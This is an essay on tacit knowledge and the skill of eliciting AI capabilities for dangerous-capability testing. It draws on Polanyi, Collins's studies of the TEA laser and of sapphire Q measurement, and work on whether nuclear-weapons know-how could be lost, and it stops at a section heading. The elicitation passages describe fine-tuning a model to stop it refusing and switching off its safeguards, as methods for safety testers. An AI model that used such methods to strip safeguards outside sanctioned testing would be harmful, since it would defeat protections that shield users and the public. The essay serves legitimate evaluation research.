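# Tacit Knowledge and the Skill of Eliciting AI Capabilities

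## What is tacit knowledge, and what does an elicitor of AI capabilities do?

Capability elicitation means finding out how much an AI model can do once someone prompts it well, gives it suitable tools and, where possible, trains it a little further. It matters most in safety testing. Frontier AI developers test their new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Outside testers, including government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms, do the same. If a tester elicits badly, the model fails at tasks it could have done, and the tester reports it as safer than it is.

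Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of hacking problems. One tester types in each problem once, sees the model solve 20% of them, and reports that it falls well short of the threshold. A more practised tester gets the same model to solve 60% of the same problems, so the safeguards apply. The numbers are invented, but developers do make commitments like this. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes capability thresholds as a core component of frontier safety frameworks and lists proper elicitation among the things that make an assessment valid.

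Outside testers also worry that they lack skills the developer's staff have. The staff may have worked with a model for months before anyone else sees it, and may have learned ways of getting good work out of it. The developer can share whatever can be written down, but outsiders have to acquire the rest more slowly or go without it. Sociologists of science call knowledge that can't be written down tacit knowledge, and they have studied the difficulty of passing it on for half a century, among people who build lasers, measure crystals and design weapons.

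### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, symbols, diagrams or code, so others can store, copy and use it without meeting that person. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully expressed in these ways, and perhaps nobody can, so people pass it on mainly through contact or practice.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born physical chemist who gave up his chair of chemistry at Manchester for one in social science, where he wrote mostly philosophy. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known statement of the idea, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell".

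Riding a bicycle is the standard example of tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually cannot explain how she does it. She may even have a wrong theory of it and still ride. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to any of them. She cannot report what she knows only by relying on it, and if she turns her attention to the separate movements, she rides worse.

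Polanyi accepted that researchers could partly describe the cyclist's skill by filming her and measuring her movements. But she could ride before they did so, which means she already knew something she could not tell. He added that such studies always stay incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment of a skill must still find the knack of putting the fragments together. People do teach skills in words, but Polanyi argued that instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out. Through that effort, the pupil discovers what the teacher was unable to say. A manual can therefore be accurate and useful but still leave out part of the skill.

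Polanyi thought this applied to more than bicycles. He wrote that a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that this knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside with a teacher's guidance.

All this concerns a single knower, whereas Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied how knowledge passes from one group of people to another. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was a master's student at the University of Essex in 1970, in need of a dissertation topic, when he wandered through the university's laboratories and met physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he was inspired by the philosophers Thomas Kuhn, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, and that he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a journal's referee told him his paper was about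 it.

Sociologists at the time traced the spread of scientific knowledge with questionnaires and citation counts. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) objected that these methods pick up only the knowledge people have already put into words, and that scientists are often unaware of where they learned the rest. So he studied laboratories building a laser, where success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't. He could ask the members of each laboratory what they had read, whom they had visited and who had come to work with them. He met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone.

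Collins later defined tacit knowledge, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. This includes both knowledge that can never be put into words and knowledge that could be, but that nobody has yet tried to explain or that somebody has a reason to keep secret. A visiting scientist who fails to copy a lab's apparatus cannot easily tell which kind she is missing.

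### What an elicitor does

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the current official account of elicitation. It is a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. A test of how a customer-service assistant will behave on an ordinary day needs to measure typical performance, while a test of whether a model could help a determined attacker needs to measure something close to the most the model can do. Elicitation is a safety problem because of this second kind of test.

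An elicitor might, for example, test whether a language model can find a security flaw in a piece of software. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and the elicitor begins with the input text, called the prompt. She might reword the task to remove an ambiguity, ask the model to split the problem into steps before answering, or change the format to one the model handles better. If the model refuses the task, she has to decide whether it has an ability that someone else could elicit.

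An elicitor also chooses settings and budgets. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget limits how many a model may use. Many models also let users adjust how much reasoning they do before answering. According to the Network, more reasoning generally gives better results at higher cost, and the difference can be especially large in fields such as advanced mathematics.

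The elicitor can then add tools, such as a command line, a program that runs code, or an internet connection. To use them well over a long task, the model needs a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can work as an agent. With a scaffold, the model in the example can run the software, see what breaks, revise its guess about where the flaw is and try again for hours, rather than reading the software once and guessing. Some elicitors also have several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

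Repeated attempts matter more than people tend to expect. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 92% chance in fifty. Whether a tester should count success this way depends on the danger being tested for. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, so forty-nine failed attempts do little to hinder them.

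In fine-tuning, the elicitor trains the finished model further on a modest number of examples, perhaps to teach it the format of a tool or to stop it refusing requests. This changes the model itself, so it requires more access than the other techniques.

Together these methods greatly improve a model's measured performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which the gains were comparable to multiplying a model's training compute by five to twenty. A careless tester may therefore see only the performance expected of a model trained with a small fraction of the compute.

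An elicitor who knows a list of techniques still has to work out which one to use, though. She learns this largely by reading records of failed runs and working out why they failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, set out a procedure for this in 2024. The tester does some basic elicitation first and then sorts the failures that remain. Some are spurious, as when the scaffold cuts off half of the instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. The tester should fix these or count the run as a success, because they aren't evidence about what the model can do. Others look like real limits, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The tester should make an honest attempt to fix these and accept any that remain. Trade-offs fall in between, where a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, an agent that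 checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes.

METR offered all this as informed guesswork. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this procedure or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure differ as it described. Sorting failures into these kinds also takes judgement. An elicitor with a failed run in front of her is much like Polanyi's medical student at the bedside, who has a list of symptoms and a particular patient to diagnose. The comparison is an inference, since Polanyi wrote long before such models existed, but the AI Security Institute does call elicitation "part science, part craft".

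An elicitor can also adjust her prompts too much. If she keeps testing them against the same questions, she will end up with prompts that suit only those questions, and her score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful to experiment with, a tuning set of typically 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and a final 20–30% that the tester leaves unseen until the end and uses for the reported score.

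Danger tests, however, usually err the other way, by underestimating what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would have drawn out. In the invented example at the start, the gap was 40 percentage points, but the first tester couldn't have known that because she had only her own score of 20%. People discover a gap when someone else gets a higher score, and even that score gives only the gap's minimum size. *The Elicitation Game* notes that in many cases people have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after the models' release.

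### Access, computing resources and skill

An outside tester may get less out of a model than its developer does because the developer's staff are better at elicitation, or because the tester has too little access to the model or too little computing power. Any of these can produce the same low score, so the score alone doesn't show that the tester is less skilled.

Access means what the developer lets the tester do. A tester who reaches a model only through a public interface may be unable to fine-tune it or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse requests. She may also have a slightly different model from the developer's. Companies that serve a model to users sometimes store its numbers at lower precision to save memory, or reduce how much text it can take in at once, and the Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.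 It advises testers to check early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. That is sensible advice, but the tester can't identify the cause from the discrepancy alone, since the fault might lie in the provider's settings or in her own prompts.

Fifty attempts at a task cost about five times as much as ten, and long agent runs use up tokens quickly. The Network's guide acknowledges that outside testers will often be short of money and computing power, but it doesn't specify which parts of its advice they should drop first.

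Elicitation skill is what a person or team must know and be able to do to make good use of the access and resources they have. When considering how much different attackers could get out of a model, the AI Security Institute distinguishes the technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, the subject expertise needed to write effective prompts and judge the answers, and computing resources. A tester also needs both the technical ability and the subject expertise. Someone who is very good at building scaffolds but knows no virology will have trouble telling a good answer about viruses from a bad one that is fluently written.

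METR published some basic agents for others to use and said it expected AI labs to have significantly better ones, with more advanced browsing tools, better use of images, more computing per action and better ways to manage long tasks. More computing per action mostly takes money. A better way to manage long tasks probably began as somebody's skill, but once it exists as software, the lab could give an outsider a copy to run without learning how to build one. A difference in scores between the lab's agent and METR's would combine the effects of money, skill and software.

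Collins had to make the same distinction for physicists. He wrote that one scientist might succeed at an experiment where another fails because the second has poor hand-eye coordination, lacks the right equipment or specimens, or lacks tacit knowledge. When Western laboratories failed for years to match a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire, they could not at first be sure whether the Russians had better technique or better crystals. An outside tester who gets a disappointing score from a model is in a similar position. This parallel is an inference, since Collins was not writing about AI testing, but it suggests that a fair comparison would give the outside team the developer's access and budget, so that any remaining difference is due to skill.

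In practice, skill is never cleanly separate from budget and access. A large budget can make up for a clumsy prompt, since enough attempts will sometimes succeed anyway. People who have never been allowed to fine-tune a frontier model have had little chance to become good at it, so limited access leaves them less skilled later.

A developer or a government can grant access and computing resources by contract or with money. Skill may be harder to transfer, and how hard depends on two empirical questions. The first is which parts of elicitation skill are so hard to write down that even a good guide leaves them out. The second is whether people learn the skill as they learn laboratory skills, through visits and shared work, or more easily because so much of it ends up as code.

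## What happened when laboratories tried to copy a laser and a measurement?

Much of the evidence that laboratory skills spread through visits and shared work comes from two studies by Collins. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories' attempts to copy a new type of laser from Canada. Nearly thirty years later he watched physicists in Glasgow try to repeat a measurement that only a group in Moscow had made. In both cases competent scientists worked from published descriptions and still failed for a long time.

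### The TEA laser

A gas laser produces its beam by running an electric current through a gas. Raising the gas pressure can raise the power, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump across in a single arc, like a spark, instead of spreading evenly through the gas. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its builders used electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. They named it the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had had one running in secret since early 1968.

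The laser was small, and its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the first design could build another in a few days. A later design, the double discharge laser, might take several weeks because some of its parts were hard to machine. Money and equipment therefore explain little of the trouble other laboratories had.

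In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through applications to the Science Research Council, and looked up who had cited the original papers. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already had. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories. Later he conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

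Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. When he turned to early gravitational-wave detectors, he had no such clear sign of success, because physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. He later called this problem the experimenters' regress.

Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints, internal reports and journal articles, and all failed. Most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short item in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first journal article, published that June, gave more detail but not enough to build the laser.

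Laboratories left some details out of their articles on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins concluded that the early articles were little more than claims to priority. In 2021 he remembered them differently, telling Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. The difference matters because failure to build the laser from good articles would show that the skill is hard to put into writing, while failure to build it from thin ones would mainly show that scientists keep secrets.

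The 1974 paper supports the first reading for the early articles. In a footnote, Collins describes something closer to a test of the second. A later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from the article began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to use graphite instead of aluminium for the electrodes and to contract the work out. Collins didn't yet know whether the laser worked.

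The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve transfers of this kind. Four involved a long-term move by somebody, such as a visiting fellow or a student on a placement, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. Groups often built a laser after one visit, found that it failed, and then telephoned or went back. In an interview published as *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins said it was "a very clean result" that everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one. But many attempts failed even after such contact.

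### Why visits failed

Sometimes the experts didn't know what mattered. One of the scientists who developed the double discharge laser told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A British group built what they took to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but theirs didn't work. They couldn't explain why and gave up. Another scientist said that laboratories didn't normally demonstrate their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

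In Collins's most striking example, one model of the laser needed electrodes with a particular curved surface, the Rogowski profile. The laboratory that had developed the model supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. The equations were correct, but the builders couldn't tell from them how closely the electrodes had to match the curve.

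Inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose changes in current, caused similar trouble, because too much of it spoils a laser that depends on very short pulses. A scientist at Origin realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought insignificant. He said that only his previous experience had let him see this. In the later interview with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. A builder working from a circuit diagram, which usually doesn't show how far apart the parts are, would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long and its inductance too high. A builder who had visited a working laser would put up an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

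Other visits failed because the hosts held something back. Nobody reported an outright refusal, and nearly everyone told Collins their laboratory was open to anyone who wanted to look round. But a host could show a visitor only part of the apparatus, or answer every question and volunteer nothing. Visitors then left without learning what they hadn't thought to ask about. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". People admitted to this tactic only when Collins pressed them with detailed technical questions.

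The laboratories were competing, and scientists in small ones feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and move faster. The British defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to fear, and it became the main source of help for the others. Among the remaining six British laboratories, eight of the fifteen possible pairs didn't know of each other's interest in the laser. When Collins told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first didn't try to contact the second.

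Who learned from whom depended a good deal on personal ties. Eleven of the twelve transfers grew out of an earlier connection, such as having worked together or exchanged information about other equipment. In one case, a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked in another department of the source laboratory. The only transfer that began with a letter from a stranger looked very fragile at first, but became more secure once students went to work at the source laboratory.

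Collins also heard of two attempts to learn how to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one. Both failed, and every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser. Collins's evidence can't show whether elicitation skill is passed on in the same way. If it is, an outside tester would learn more from the engineer who ran a developer's tests than from a well-briefed liaison officer.

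Collins studied one device in a dozen laboratories, and he chose it because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there. The field was new, so scientists had not already picked up the relevant skills as students, and much of what they needed to know was in visible objects. He warned that the case probably suited his point unusually well. He also allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading about it. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser. Contact may therefore have been a much quicker and more reliable way to get a working laser, but not the only way.

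### The quality factor of sapphire

The second study concerns the quality factor, or *Q*, of sapphire crystals, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away. A bell with a high *Q* rings for a long time after one blow. If an object vibrates *f* times a second, and its vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in a time *τ*, then *Q* = π*fτ*. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes between six and seven minutes to shrink to 37% if *Q* is 5×10⁷, and about 53 minutes if *Q* is 4×10⁸.

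Physicists wanted the figure because they were planning new detectors for gravitational waves, which are extremely faint ripples in space and time. These detectors bounce laser light off heavy mirrors, and the mirrors' own vibrations can mask the signal. In a material with a high *Q*, those vibrations stay within a narrow band of frequencies and interfere less. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this. According to Collins, until the summer of 1999 none of them measured a value above about 5×10⁷, an eighth of the highest Russian figure.

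The low Western values were weak evidence against the Russians' higher ones. Energy can leak out of a vibrating crystal in many ways that an experimenter won't notice, but there are few ways for it to leak in, so mistakes nearly always make the *Q* look too low. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities usually err in the same direction, though this comparison is an inference that Collins doesn't make.

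Western physicists had other reasons for doubt. Early Russian work on sapphire was for cruise missile guidance systems, and the Moscow group let people think that it might have special crystals developed for military use. After the Cold War, few Western scientists knew how to rank Russian laboratories. Braginsky was well known, and the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had in effect sponsored him in the West, but the American experimentalist Robert Dicke had publicly disputed one of his group's early results on another subject. A Moscow scientist told Collins that certain Western universities had made it known that they distrusted the sapphire measurements.

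In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week working in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he said had a high *Q*. The Glasgow physicists worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different ways of suspending it, each at several pressures, but measured no *Q* higher than about 2×10⁷. When they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had told them.

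The Glasgow group went on believing Checkhov, though it would have been reasonable to doubt him by then. Their leader, whom Collins calls Donald, said their trust came from sitting at the apparatus with him. When Checkhov suggested a slight change, the reading improved, and when he warned that a change would make things worse, it did. This was some evidence for his claim, since a person who can predict the effect of each adjustment probably understands the experiment. But it wasn't a measurement of high *Q*, and by January 1999 nobody in Glasgow had seen one.

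Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and the group spent ninety hours in the laboratory in one week. In mid-June they measured a *Q* above 10⁸, at least twice the best earlier Western value. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, which largely ruled out the idea that the high values depended on Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford, again on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

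### What the Glasgow physicists learned

To measure *Q*, the experimenter hangs a cylinder of sapphire, five to ten centimetres long, in a loop of thread or wire around its middle, and clamps the ends of the loop above it. She pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an alternating electric field, switches the field off, and tracks the vibration with a laser as it decays. In a high-*Q* crystal, the vibration takes about twenty minutes to decay enough for a good measurement. Meanwhile, energy escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. She therefore measures the *Q* of the crystal and its suspension together, and the skill lies in keeping the suspension's losses small.

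Donald thought the main thing his group had learned was patience. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they would have been tempted to accept it as the *Q* of the crystal. Checkhov would carry on for days, changing things by tiny amounts, before he believed a result like that. Identical readings might mean only that the suspension was losing the same amount of energy each time.

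This kind of patience is practical only if each run is quick, and Checkhov had ways of speeding the runs up. The Glasgow group had been pumping the chamber down for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long, accepted a pressure ten or a hundred times higher, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung his crystals on very short threads, whereas the Glasgow group had used lengths like those planned for the real detectors. A thread drains energy from the crystal when one of the thread's natural frequencies is close to the crystal's. In a short thread these frequencies are further apart, so the experimenter is less likely to hit one by accident and waste the run.

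The thread's material also affected the *Q*. The Glasgow physicists had been using steel piano wire, and Checkhov gave them fine Chinese silk, which the Russians had found by trial and error to be better than other silks. Fine tungsten wire could improve the *Q* by a further factor of two, but it was very sensitive to the clamp and had to be polished to a degree that nobody could describe, so they did most of their runs with silk and saved tungsten for the end.

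Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book, published in English in 1985, that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. The Glasgow group had used a commercial laboratory grease, and switched to lard after watching Checkhov. In one of his methods, he greased a thick Italian silk thread, wiped off most of the lard, and hung the crystal from it. This left a faint ring of grease on the crystal, which he then rehung with the fine thread sitting in the ring. A physicist whom Collins calls Ericson explained that the crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. He judged the amount by looking at the ring. On the run that Collins watched, the *Q* came out slightly low, and Ericson thought they hadn't used quite enough grease.

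Checkhov also greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on the person. Some people had reliable grease and others had skin too dry for the method to work at all, so the laboratory notebook recorded who had greased each thread.

The 1985 book also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, though Collins remarks that a reader could easily take it for a schematic. The lessons about the fat and the short thread had therefore been in print for more than a decade, but even a careful reader could have learned both without knowing how seriously to take them.

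### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins used the sapphire case to sort what people can learn from a laboratory visit into five kinds, a scheme he replaced in 2010. He applied the five kinds to sapphire himself, but matching them to the laser is an inference, because he had published the laser study long before.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that an expert withholds or that a publication has no room for. The laser scientists who answered questions but volunteered nothing were concealing knowledge in this sense. A physicist who leaves the pressure of her trial runs out of a paper also conceals knowledge, though innocently. Collins finds this kind philosophically uninteresting because an expert could remedy it by being more open or writing at greater length.

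Mismatched salience occurs when an expert and a learner attend to different variables among the indefinite number that might matter in a difficult experiment. Neither is hiding anything, but the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow physicists had chosen the length of their threads to resemble a real detector, so they had no reason to ask Checkhov about it. The laser builder who stood the capacitor on the bench also had no reason to ask about its position. One sentence of advice might have been enough in either case.

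Ostensive knowledge is what an expert can point to, demonstrate or let someone feel, but can't adequately describe. Two examples are the right amount of grease and the care needed with the clamp. Physicists can easily write that clamping is important, but they have no exact language for degrees of care. The Glasgow group learned how much care was needed by watching Checkhov make one minute adjustment after another.

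An expert can also do something that matters without realising it, so she can't write it down however willing she is. Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge, and a visitor may pick up the habit without either person noticing. The inductance of the laser's transformer was an example until the scientist from Origin noticed that it mattered. In his earlier version of the sapphire paper, Collins gives the example of the varnish on Stradivarius's violins. Stradivarius passed it on to his apprentices, but people had only just recognised the importance of its characteristics when Collins was writing.

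The last kind is uncognizable knowledge, which covers abilities such as forming acceptable sentences in one's own language. People acquire these abilities by living among others who have them, and can't say how they do it. Collins thought none of this knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the language of physics. In the laser paper, he had given an example from school algebra. A man might remember that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations one week in 1947, but it would make no sense to say that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week. Somewhere he had learned that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink but can stand for a different quantity in the next problem. Any list of such rules would soon become a list of every use of *x* so far, and wouldn't show how to use it next.

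These kinds overlap a good deal. Collins put the grease under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge, and he couldn't decide whether the vacuum and the thread length were concealed or merely overlooked. Nobody could use the scheme to measure how much of a skill is of each kind, but it is more useful for choosing a remedy. An outside tester hindered by a developer's secrecy needs a better agreement with the developer. A tester who doesn't know what to ask needs to watch the developer's staff at work, and more documents may not help her much.

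### Trust, and knowing how hard a skill is

A scientist who can't repeat someone else's result can give up that kind of work, keep experimenting, arrange a visit, or announce publicly that she can't confirm the result. The right choice depends partly on how likely the result is to be genuine. One physicist told Collins that his laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers for staff projects. Lining them up took so much patience that nobody would believe in them without knowing that they could work. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said.

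The Glasgow physicists trusted Checkhov before they had replicated the result, though people usually think of trust as following a successful replication. Because they trusted him, they kept going through months of failure until they succeeded. In a short summary of the paper, Collins calls trust "an essential pre-requisite" for the transfer of tacit knowledge. This single case can't establish that, because the group also got hands-on lessons, better thread and many hours at the apparatus, and no other group had the same lessons without the trust. The order of events does support a more modest claim, that without trust the physicists would have had good reason to stop in January 1999.

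A learner also has to know how hard the task is. Collins imagines someone who believes that people can learn to ride a bicycle in one minute. After a few minutes of falling off, she would begin to doubt that anyone could ride one, and so would never learn. He adds that measuring *Q* is more like golf than cycling, because it stays difficult even after the first success.

Scientific papers rarely include this information, so Collins proposed that experimenters report a second-order measure of skill, which is how hard the result was to get. He had developed the idea earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. His illustrative entry is for a group that took 17 months to get its first result, after about 165 runs with different set-ups, each lasting around a day. The group now needs about 7 runs for a new sample, with a range of roughly 1 to 13, and each run takes about two hours. It would also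 include a diagram showing how many runs its last ten samples had needed.

On these figures, the work fell from about 165 days to about 14 hours. A newcomer who read the entry would know that twenty failed runs mean very little at the start, and an experienced group that had failed twenty times on a new sample would know that something was probably wrong. Neither would learn anything about grease or clamps, but both would have a better idea of when to stop.

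The entry would take only a few lines. Collins conceded that convention discourages such entries, because scientists write as though their work were effortless, and a group that admitted to 165 runs would look weak. He was thinking of physicists, but an AI developer could just as easily report how many prompts and scaffolds its staff tried, and for how many weeks, before reaching a published score.

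### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins describes four ways an esoteric procedure becomes routine. The simplest is that people meet and learn what wasn't obvious to them before. Meeting deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge, and it accounts for most of what happened between Moscow and Glasgow. Another way is that scientists come to understand the procedure better. They discover what they had been doing without realising it, and can then write it down for people they will never meet.

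Knowledge can also spread while it is still tacit, as people pick it up from one another until it is common in the field even though nobody can put it into words. The Glasgow physicist who repeated the measurement at Stanford could have carried some of this knowledge there. Finally, somebody can build the skill into a machine, so that users don't need to learn it. By 1974 two Canadian firms were making TEA lasers under licence, and Collins reports that they had sold one to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own.

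Physicists later wrote down much of the sapphire technique. In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov of the University of Western Australia in Perth compared nylon, tantalum, tungsten and niobium suspensions and got their best results with a thin niobium wire. They also measured how wire length and grease affected *Q*, and obtained the following values.

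| Wire length | Clean | With a thin layer of grease | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 1.0×10⁷ | 5.5×10⁷ | 5.5 times |
| 36.5 mm | 2.0×10⁷ | 9.0×10⁷ | 4.5 times |
| 37.5 mm | 1.0×10⁸ | 1.5×10⁸ | 1.5 times |
| 38.0 mm | 2.9×10⁷ | 9.5×10⁷ | 3.2 times |

Changing the wire length by two millimetres raised the clean crystal's measured Q tenfold, and a further half a millimetre lost most of the gain. This sensitivity helps explain how good laboratories could stay near 5×10⁷ for years. The table also gives numbers for part of what Checkhov did by experience, and a stranger could use them, at least with the same type of crystal and wire.

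The Perth work bears on whether contact with the Russians was necessary. Locke and colleagues took their formula for losses in the wire from the Russians' book, and cited the book on the importance of the crystal's surface where the wire touches it. They mention no visit to Moscow, but physicists don't usually list their visits in a paper, so the omission proves little. If nobody from Perth learned from the Russians in person, they replicated the measurement using the book and a long series of careful trials, whereas Glasgow took three week-long exchanges to do so. Collins had already noted that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, and that an American group seemed to have measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. He accepts that scientists can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing a new method or reinventing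 the old one.

By 2003 the Russian method had become ordinary. In *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, Willems and Busby (2003) described tests at Caltech of two 40-kilogram sapphire crystals for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. They hung the crystals in wire loops that they had "mechanically polished and greased with lard", and both crystals had at least one mode of vibration with a *Q* of 2×10⁸ or more. One of Collins's scientists had said the Russian experiments involved a great deal of black magic, but Willems and Busby described their preparation of the wire in half a sentence. They didn't specify how much lard or polishing they used, so a reader who had never done it would still have had to find out how much was needed.

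Thirty years after the book appeared, physicists at the same Australian university were still finding the right suspension partly by trial and error. When Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, varied the length of the wire, they had to make a new suspension for each length. The surface and the position of the loop could change every time, so they treated each value as only a lower limit on what that length could give. They also noted that the Russians' formula agreed with experiment only qualitatively, with measured values almost ten times higher than predicted, and added a term to improve the fit.

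The detector mirrors that prompted the measurement were mostly made of materials other than sapphire. According to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016), physicists don't use sapphire in detectors that run at room temperature, because it expands too much with heat and loses energy that way. The Japanese detector KAGRA does use it, at very low temperatures, where this loss is much smaller. Its mirrors hang on sapphire fibres, and the noise depends on the fibres' quality and on how well the builders bond them to the mirrors.

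## Could the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons be lost?

The Glasgow physicists could learn from the Moscow group because its members were still measuring sapphire. If the Russians had all stopped work forty years earlier and since died, Glasgow would have had their book, with its drawing of a short suspension and its remark about pork fat, but nobody to ask about either. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi considered what would happen to nuclear weapons in similar circumstances.

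The tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost, because it lasts only while people practise and teach it. If every country stopped designing and building the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, later builders would have diagrams, instructions and perhaps some old weapons to examine, but would still have to work out a good deal for themselves. The bomb would then have been uninvented, in the sense that people would have to reinvent it rather than simply copy it. The usual view is that this is impossible, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of American defence scholars who compared the bomb's discovery to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed only about explicit knowledge, which nobody could take back after half a century of official and unofficial publication.

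In a newspaper summary for The Independent, the two wrote that people could reinvent nuclear weapons after a period of disarmament, but that it would be much harder than commonly thought. They compared this to making flint tools, a skill that industrial societies lost long ago. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they had no instructions to follow and can't be sure that they strike the stone as their ancestors did.

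No country had given up nuclear weapons and then gone two generations without them, so MacKenzie and Spinardi had to argue from indirect evidence. They looked at how the Americans built the first bombs, what weapons designers said about their own work, and how other countries fared when they tried to build their own bombs.

### What the physicists at Los Alamos had to learn

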